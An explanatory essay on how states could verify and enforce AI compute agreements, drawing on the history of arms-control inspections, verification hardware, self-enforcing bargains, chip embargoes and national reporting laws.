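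*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes putting at least three sets of computers in the sealed room, one trusted by each rival and one by a third party, so that the rivals don't need a computer they both trust. All the sets would receive the same records, and no answer would leave the room unless they agreed. A fused-glass splitter would send identical copies of every outgoing signal to both countries. Inspectors can check the splitter with a microscope because it contains no electronics.

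This arrangement still depends on guards, honest installation and good shielding. Radio signals or power lines could carry information out of the building, though a small leak may not matter. At one kilobit per second, an operator would need about 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte file of model weights. The sealed room needs much stricter protection because the inspectors' own computers handle secrets there. At the same speed, those computers could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second.

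Even a refusal to agree can reveal information. If a government programmed its computer to report an error whenever it detected a particular secret, the missing answer would reveal that the secret was there. The parties would therefore need to limit the number of errors and investigate any beyond that limit.

### When better monitoring creates more doubt

A minor change could start the cycle Daley describes, in which fear of spying leads one state to disclose less and its rival to demand more. For example, a country might switch from daily to monthly totals of chip use to hide when its next model will be ready. Its rival, now less sure it could spot a secret training run in time, might then ask for power readings as well.

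This is a serious problem for detailed reports, but less so for a fixed answer. In the worked example, inspectors could check 635 slices instead of 14 and still receive only one word, so they would gain confidence without asking the other country to disclose more. Harack similarly argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. But the cycle could start again if the rival stopped trusting the equipment or demanded a lower threshold.

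Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Before inspectors used a method, a technical body would test how much it revealed when they asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. The parties would also limit how long anyone could store the results.

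The splitter provides part of this, because the inspected state sees everything that leaves through the monitored cable. Checking that a foreign government has deleted its copy is much harder, so the safest approach is to avoid sending sensitive data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. This shows that researchers can test for leaks in small cases, but Daley cautions that it does not show that a whole inspection system could contain them against a hostile state. No such system could control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

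### How much doubt should a government accept?

Whatever verification techniques inspectors use, governments must still decide how much risk of cheating to tolerate. The more a country could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage will therefore demand a much higher chance of detection than one that mainly wants early warning.

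Each government must also decide how to handle false alarms. Treating every failed test as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheating government dismiss its failures as false alarms.

Daley wants independent teams to test suspected ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, and to publish how uncertain their results are. Officials could then tell a serious weakness from an objection raised to block an agreement. They would still have to choose how much uncertainty to accept.

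Negotiators faced the same choice over nuclear testing. In early 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, while supporters stressed that this would be hard to do in secret. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal.

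## What does the history of arms inspection show?

Arms inspectors have usually caught large violations at the sites they could visit, but have often missed weapons programmes hidden elsewhere. It is harder to show that inspection made anyone safer, because governments have mostly accepted inspectors when they already wanted restraint and turned them away when relations soured. If a period under a treaty was calm, the treaty may have contributed little to that calm.

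| Agreement | What states disclosed | Who checked | Main known cheating | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Number and size of large warships | Spies and newspapers | Some ships heavier than declared | Battleship building paused until Japan left |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Silos and radars left visible from above | Satellites | A Soviet radar in a forbidden place | Launcher numbers froze, but warheads multiplied |
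| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Missiles, bases and factories | Each other's inspectors | A Russian cruise missile, after inspections ended | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |
| START I and New START, 1994–2026, with a gap | Long-range weapons and their movements | Each other's inspectors and satellites | No large breach of the limits | Arsenals shrank, then the limits lapsed |
| Nuclear safeguards, since 1970 | Nuclear material | An international agency | Secret work in Iraq and North Korea | Few new nuclear powers |
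| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Stockpiles and chemical plants | An international agency | Syria's hidden weapons | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Voluntary reports | No standing inspectors | A huge Soviet programme | Defectors exposed it |

### Ships and silos

Arms limits have been easiest to check when they covered things too big to hide. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, and a second treaty followed in London in 1930. Navies told each other when they began a large ship and how big it would be. Spies and reporters supplied the rest of the information, since a battleship took years to build in an open yard. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty as saying in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Spies could miss a small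 excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought that hardly mattered.

This confidence was justified about which ships existed, but less so about what they could do. Several navies built cruisers heavier than they declared. After Japan left the treaties at the end of 1936, it built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and the Allies underestimated its guns for most of the Second World War.

The naval treaties stopped most battleship construction for over a decade, but the navies competed in cruisers instead, because the 1922 treaty did not limit their number. Talks on limiting armies and aircraft failed. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have revealed this to France, which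 might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection against Germany.

States later used satellites to monitor missile silos, as they had used spies to monitor shipyards. An American proposal to freeze long-range missiles failed in 1964, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their launchers in the SALT I agreement and limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side check the other's compliance without inspectors. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Soviet Union was also far behind in 1964 and had roughly caught up by 1972, which made a freeze much more attractive to it.

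American satellites detected the most famous violation, a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the two countries negotiated new treaties during the dispute, so cheating does not always end arms control.

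SALT I was less successful at stopping the arms race because it limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union then added thousands of warheads. An AI agreement that counted chips could have the same result if developers competed harder over algorithms, which inspectors cannot count.

### How much checking is enough?

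The best-known dispute in the failed 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests was whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied this and later disputes in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). Daley draws on Gallagher's history to argue that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgment. Scientists can estimate how large an explosion must be for their instruments to detect it and how often an earthquake will cause a false alarm, but those estimates don't determine how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

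The superpowers also disagreed about what inspection was for, regardless of how well instruments such as seismometers worked. A study published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that Americans saw promises to disarm as empty without adequate controls. The Soviet government saw inspection without disarmament as close to espionage.

The treaty they did sign in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop either country from developing weapons. Both carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all underground.

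Better methods of detecting nuclear tests later made it easier to agree on a ban, but political disagreement remained. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect explosions, and in 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. Their work helped produce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, whose sensors have detected all six of North Korea's tests. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

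American officials have also tightened their standard. Nitze's test of timely detection covered only militarily significant breaches. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Secretary of State James Baker later added that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of minor violations, even when these posed no immediate danger. A government that applied Baker's test to AI would have to worry about every missing rack of chips.

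### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles sat on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but dropped the demand after realising that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories working on stealth and radar. The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites and placed permanent monitors at one missile factory in each country.

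Both sides began inspecting quickly. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the first 60 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By 2001, when the treaty's inspections ended on schedule, the Americans had made 851 and the Soviets and their successors 540, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. About thirty Americans lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and checked the trucks that came out.

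Inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit only listed sites, which limited what they could find. In 1990 the United States learned from East Germany, rather than from an inspector, that the East Germans had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty and had not mentioned them during the negotiations.

The treaty ended over a missile that Russia developed after the inspections had stopped. The United States raised concerns from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia denied the violation. Continued inspections might have deterred Russia from developing the missile, but the monitors had watched only one Russian factory and could easily have missed a cruise missile made elsewhere.

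The START treaties applied similar methods to long-range weapons. The first allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year and ran for fifteen years, until December 2009. New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 18 broader inspections a year. The Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections and more than 14,700 notifications about weapons in the treaty's first seven years. That was the maximum number of inspections for the two countries over that period, so both used their full quotas, including during and after the crisis over Crimea.

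New START then broke down for political reasons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume after it invaded Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and in June the United States stopped notifying Russia about US missiles, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later there was no dialogue at all, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

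### Nuclear safeguards and secret sites

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that none of it goes into bombs. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

For its first two decades, this system focused on what states had declared. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb, partly at a complex inspectors were visiting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments agreed on a stronger arrangement, which makes it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious places and has had no known major failure.

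The inspection record is encouraging but limited, since Baker counts at most a few attempts at serious cheating under the strongest systems. If there were three, a system that caught only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The count would also omit any cheating that was never discovered.

Detecting violations did not always stop a determined state from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

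Complying with an arms agreement did not guarantee that a country would be safe from attack. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the inspectors had been visiting. A government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors would probably remember this, although nobody has shown that inspection data helped to choose the targets.

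### Iraq, 1991–2003

In April 1991, after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new UN commission handled the rest. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

At first Iraq had much to hide. Inspectors uncovered a large nuclear programme and destroyed stocks of chemical weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed other weapons without keeping proper records, which later made it hard to prove that they were gone. It also concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

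By 1996 Iraq had suspended these programmes, although Saddam hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so mainly out of fear for the regime's survival. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters.

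In Iraq, the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most sensitive. Saddam lived in his palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons, was also responsible for protecting him. Almost every visit that Iraq blocked involved the palaces or this office. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

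In December 1998 the UN weapons inspectors left Iraq, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Their targets included the security services that protected Saddam, which must have confirmed his suspicions. The inspectors did not return for almost four years. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing, but this did not surprise them, because Iraq had hidden so much before.

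A hypothetical example shows why that reasoning was so hard to overcome. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that a weapons programme exists, and that spies would miss a real one 90% of the time. If the spies find nothing, the chance falls only to 78%. Suppose instead that inspectors with full access would miss a real programme only 10% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls from 80% to 29%. Iraq's refusal left American officials with the kind of evidence that spies provide.

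Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They entered a presidential palace, made more than 700 inspections in less than four months, and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. The United States still invaded in March 2003.

Coe and Vaynman believe that the war would not have happened if inspection had posed no danger to the regime, because Iraq could then have let inspectors go everywhere. This is doubtful, because Iraq did give inspectors broad access in the last few months before the war, and it came too late to change American minds. Removing Saddam had also been official American policy since 1998, so he had little reason to think that disarming would save him. Investigators after the war offered another motive for his behavior, which was that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, but he could easily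 have feared both Iran and the CIA.

An AI inspectorate could avoid the worst of this if it kept intelligence officers off its teams and if the states that sent inspectors were not trying to overthrow the government they inspected, though the second condition is harder to write into a treaty.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most complete disarmament record of any treaty with inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction. OPCW inspectors also visit private chemical plants, which shows that companies can tolerate international inspection of dual-use technology.

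Inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has also been weakest at finding undeclared weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back, and UN and OPCW investigators found that it used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. In March 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian agents used another nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Russia denies responsibility. Hiding a few grams of poison is far easier than hiding 100,000 AI chips, so these failures are more relevant to small AI projects than to the largest training runs.

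Egel and Vaynman observe that Syria's violations did not lead other members to start using chemical weapons. No government demanded a challenge inspection in Syria.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. After signing in 1972, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, starting in 1989.

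Secrecy seems to have encouraged the Soviet effort too. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, had long believed the United States was running a similar programme. In December 1991 he toured several American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States had no such programme. This is one of the clearest cases of a visit correcting a false fear, although it came nearly two decades late and the Soviet Union collapsed the same month. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits broke down within a few years over disputes about access.

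### Watching without limits

The Open Skies Treaty is in one way the closest precedent for Daley's agreement, because it gave states information without limiting any weapon. From 2002 its members, including Russia and the United States, flew unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory at short notice. Egel and Vaynman consider these flights critical to the American response when Russia moved against Ukraine in 2014. The United States could also show allies the pictures without exposing its spy satellites.

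Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea. Russia restricted flights over its Baltic territory of Kaliningrad, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia left the following year. A neutral source of shared facts is valuable in a dispute, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to let others see what it is doing.

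### Patterns across treaties

Researchers at a sprint held in April 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, looked for patterns across many treaties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and reported three findings:

- In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other about 95% of the time. Treaties among many states use an international body's inspectors 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-state treaties.
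- All ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, are in two-state treaties.
- International bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

The jointly run secretariat in Daley's US–China agreement would be unusual, because governments in two-party agreements have nearly always preferred to send their own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international body for a wider AI treaty, with continuous monitoring of computing and inspectors as a backup. They also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

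*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second study, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly their terms provide for checking, with the most weight on the number of checks and the depth of access. START I scored 59, New START 57 and INF 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although the weapons it bans could kill millions. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored on average just 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explain the exceptions to this pattern better than the danger of the weapons does. The most thorough systems came from rivals with similar strength and similar reasons to demand access.

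These scores measure the treaties' written terms, not whether inspectors caught cheats or whether wars became less likely. Different weights would change the ranking. The scores still suggest that warning governments about the dangers of AI will not by itself produce strong inspections.

### What the United States and China have let each other check

The United States and China have never signed a treaty under which each inspects the other's weapons. Pan writes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that China nonetheless let American weapons scientists and intelligence staff visit nearly all of its nuclear weapons facilities, including its test site at Lop Nur. What the visitors learned about the site's tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests. In return, the Americans shared methods for guarding nuclear material and verifying arms agreements.

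Siegfried Hecker led the American side of the laboratory exchanges with China in the 1990s. In an account from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), he argues that cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear power. But China chose what to show, and the visits gave neither country a lasting right to check the other. In 2018 the US government heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and possible military use.

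Inspections have been more regular in business. American law requires regulators to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, but China had long refused to allow this, citing state secrets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Back in business* explains that China agreed in August 2022, when more than 200 Chinese companies faced removal from the exchanges. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022) reports that the American regulator said it would choose its targets without consulting China, while the Chinese regulator said the two sides would plan inspections together. That December, after inspecting two audit firms in Hong Kong, the American regulator announced that it had received complete access.

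American officials also visit Chinese companies to confirm that they are using controlled technology as promised. In September 2024 the US official in charge of enforcing export controls said China had become more helpful with these checks since the pandemic, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

These are better precedents for checking chips in a commercial data centre than for entering a military one. They are also mostly one-way: China accepted inspections because its companies wanted American money and technology, and no comparable arrangement sends Chinese inspectors into American companies. An AI agreement would have to cover military data centres and let each side inspect the other.

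### Did inspection cause stability?

States tend to sign treaties they already find tolerable, so countries with inspection treaties may be calmer than others even if inspection has no effect.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Fifty are fairly calm and each have a 10% chance of a crisis in the next decade, while fifty are hostile and each have a 50% chance. Forty of the calm pairs and ten of the hostile ones sign treaties that have no effect. On average, nine of the 50 pairs with treaties will have a crisis, compared with 21 of the 50 without, so the treaties will seem to have cut the risk of a crisis by more than half.

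The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because some governments turn to arms control when they are frightened. Serious work on nuclear treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that hostile states accept intrusive monitoring when political change makes them unsure what a rival wants. They sign nothing if they are certain the rival will cheat, and they do not need inspectors if they trust it. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since American officials were still debating in September 1987 whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate.

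Vaynman's work gives good reason to doubt that only friendly states accept inspection. It does not show that inspection then improves relations, a question Vaynman deliberately sets aside. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably explains both the INF Treaty's inspections and much of the calm that followed.

Better evidence comes from changes in transparency that had little to do with relations at the time. The first spy satellites arrived during a tense period and corrected American fears of a missile gap, which supports the case for transparency. The pandemic interrupted New START inspections, but the United States and Russia still extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. They continued to exchange data and monitor each other by satellite, so a year without inspections evidently did not cause a panic. Inspections did not resume when relations collapsed in 2022, so in this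 case at least, politics affected inspection more than the reverse.

### From missiles to training runs

The practical methods of arms inspection carry over fairly well to AI. States have agreed to reveal the locations of nuclear bases, and have let foreigners count missiles and inspect private factories. These steps are at least as sensitive as counting chips in a commercial data centre. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, which supports Baker's advice to start with a partial system for AI.

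Other differences are less helpful. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical inspectors can ask whether a banned substance is present, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. This matters less for an agreement that only counts computing power. Pay could be a more immediate problem, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules for chemical inspections have also changed little since 1997, whereas AI abilities can change greatly in six months to two years.

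Negotiators also had more time with missiles. Ten extra missiles built in secret would not have overturned the nuclear balance, so inspectors could miss a few and still catch a dangerous build-up. One hidden training run might matter much more if a single model could give a country a decisive advantage.

Daley identifies the deepest difference between nuclear and AI inspection. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction in a war, and inspection helped to confirm a balance that already existed. A government that expects AI to let it win outright sees no such balance, and no past treaty offers much guidance on persuading it to let a rival inspect its AI development.

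## What could hold a state to its duty to disclose?

A state could be held to its duty to disclose mainly by its own interest in keeping the agreement alive. No court or police force can compel the United States or China to disclose, so either could stop whenever it valued secrecy more than the other's cooperation. Other countries could respond with penalties, such as withholding chips or closing markets, but these work much better against small states than against the two leaders in AI. Military force, the harshest penalty, could start the kind of war that supporters of transparency hope to prevent.

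### Agreements that enforce themselves

An agreement enforces itself when each party would lose more from its collapse than it could gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such an agreement, in which states add verification devices to their AI chips. The devices would not block forbidden work, but each state would know that the others would retaliate if it broke the rules or withheld proof of compliance. They would probably do so by ending their own compliance, which would leave everyone in more danger.

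Suppose an agreement is worth 2 units a year to a state, and the state values each year's benefits 5% less than those of the year before. If the agreement ended from next year onwards, the state would lose benefits it values at 38 units. A secret training run with a one-off gain of 20 units would not be worth that loss. A run that brought a decisive advantage probably would be, because the state would no longer need the other side's cooperation.

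States can enforce an exchange of information by withholding their own in proportion to the breach. If China stopped reporting on three data centres, the United States could stop reporting on three of its own, and resume when China did. But each suspension leaves both governments with less warning at a time when they already suspect each other.

Other agreements rely on states to penalize violations that may not have harmed them directly. Countries that violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to civilian nuclear technology, become diplomatically isolated and face sanctions from the UN Security Council, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. But the United States and China can both veto Security Council sanctions. Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, while everyone shares the benefit, so each government would rather let others impose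 them.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager work out when a self-enforcing bargain could stop a race between two states. In this bargain, the leader shares some of its technology, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research.

In their model, both states want to be first to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any new discovery by the leading state could be the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or α/2 to each state if both have it.

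Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends for good and the states go back to competing. While it lasts, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets free technology that the leader has already tested, and both suffer fewer accidents.

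In one example, α is 0.9, winning the race brings 1 per period and losing it costs 4. Researchers make a discovery in 40% of periods, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the leader working alone would need 25 periods on average. The result depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

- With a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race.
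- With a gap of two, both states keep the bargain.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. Each discovery it shares costs it 0.45 per period, or about 9 in total at the model's discount rate of 5%.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Lower stakes can make the bargain harder to keep. If the harm from losing the race is 1 instead of 4, no gap between the leader and the laggard will sustain the bargain. The laggard would be willing to give up, but the leader would not fear a race enough to keep sharing.

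Whether the two states race also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out, sometimes even when the leader offers nothing. If it is very high, the states will race however large the gap between them. This is a concern for AI, which already earns its developers a great deal of money.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but it would have less reason to keep paying as it pulled further ahead. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before the payments stopped. Sharing technology, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. In some cases, though, only cash works.

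The technology-sharing bargain can work without perfect inspection. The laggard may decide against secret research, even if the leader cannot see it, when the breakthrough is far off or an accident would probably expose the work. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand them over one at a time on a fixed schedule. But a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so bad luck can end the arrangement.

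Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states without getting something in return. The superpowers revised the text from late 1967, and the final treaty promised members help with civilian nuclear technology. The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. Some studies find that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely.

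The United States and China may be too close in AI development for the bargain to hold. It also requires the laggard to let the leader win, and a supply of older technology would be poor compensation for a government that fears domination. Such a government might respond with sabotage or war, which the model leaves out. The bargain would better suit countries far behind both, since they could accept inspection in return for technology they had little hope of developing first.

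### What other states can withhold

| Pressure | Who holds it | Works best against | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | States without a chip industry | Lost sales, and a stronger rival industry later |
| Markets and AI services | United States, China, European Union | Small, open economies | Lost trade and customers |
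| Extra inspection, then suspended benefits | Members of the agreement | Members that value the benefits | Little at first, then the loss of shared information |
| National law | Each government | Its own companies | Regulators' time, and slower companies at home |

Control over chips is the pressure most specific to AI. In the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but suppliers would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even to another member. Chips last only a few years, but a state with a factory could keep making more long after it left the agreement.

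A chip embargo works slowly. If a state with 3 million H100s could buy no more and lost a quarter of its remaining chips each year, it would still have about 950,000 after four years, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. The state would fall behind rivals with newer chips, but the embargo would not stop a run already under way.

Embargoes also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues note that American controls on exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries hinder harmless uses as well as military ones. The controls also encourage targeted countries to build their own chip industries, as China is doing. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification, and steering small buyers towards renting chips through the cloud. A provider can end a rental immediately but cannot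 recall a chip it has sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. An embargo stops working when a state can carry out a forbidden run with the chips it already has or can smuggle in. As developers learn to do more with less compute, more states will be able to do this.

### Blacklists and market access

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, shows that a body can put pressure on states without legal force. Experts evaluate each country, and the FATF puts those with serious failings on a "grey list" for closer monitoring or a "black list" of high-risk countries. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) observe that the FATF has no formal authority to make countries change their policies, but that its lists make non-compliance costly.

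The FATF's steps are fairly predictable. According to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), fifteen or more poor ratings on technical compliance are one route to the grey list. Only the black list obliges banks to make extra checks on business with a country, but grey-listing can still hurt because investors and banks react on their own. Just Security reports that Mauritius had less access to international finance after the FATF grey-listed it in February 2020. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association describes the listings of six African countries, each of which spent between two and nearly five years on the grey list.

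Large countries have less to fear from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). AML Intelligence, a trade publication, notes that critics often accuse the FATF of political bias, including an unwillingness to list or expel certain countries. The FACT Coalition, a US group that campaigns for financial transparency, warns that a weak evaluation could damage the United States' credibility and raise the cost of some transactions. Those consequences would hardly persuade a government to reveal a project that it expected to bring military supremacy.

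An AI agreement could use similar lists to decide who may rent computing power or use the best models. Wagman (2026), a former chair of the FATF's risk group, proposes that independent panels of public and private experts judge states and companies by results. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. Denying AI services would work best against countries without strong models of their own. The enforcer's companies would lose customers, some to a rival's services or to models that anyone can download.

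### Laws that bind companies

There are good precedents for using domestic law to bind companies to a treaty. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply it to American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

AI laws already require some reporting. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a California law that makes companies report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control. New York gives companies about 72 hours to report. China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. These reports go to domestic authorities, so an international agreement would have to oblige governments to pass them on.

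National law is the easiest way to make private laboratories disclose, but it works only if the government is willing to punish its own companies. A government that wanted a secret project could exempt the developer or do the work itself. The treaty would therefore have to hold the state responsible for its companies' failure to disclose. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds a useful safeguard by making retaliation against whistleblowers a breach in itself.

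### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Their final agreement would ban large training runs and some research, but they also sketch a path towards it in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start to track chips and declare some of what they find.
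2. Each year, the two governments confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems and the data centres behind them, but not the weights or algorithms. They also give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on society.
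6. The world builds superintelligence under continued safeguards.

The second stage closely resembles Daley's agreement, and states could stop there. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as one possible path, not a recommendation.

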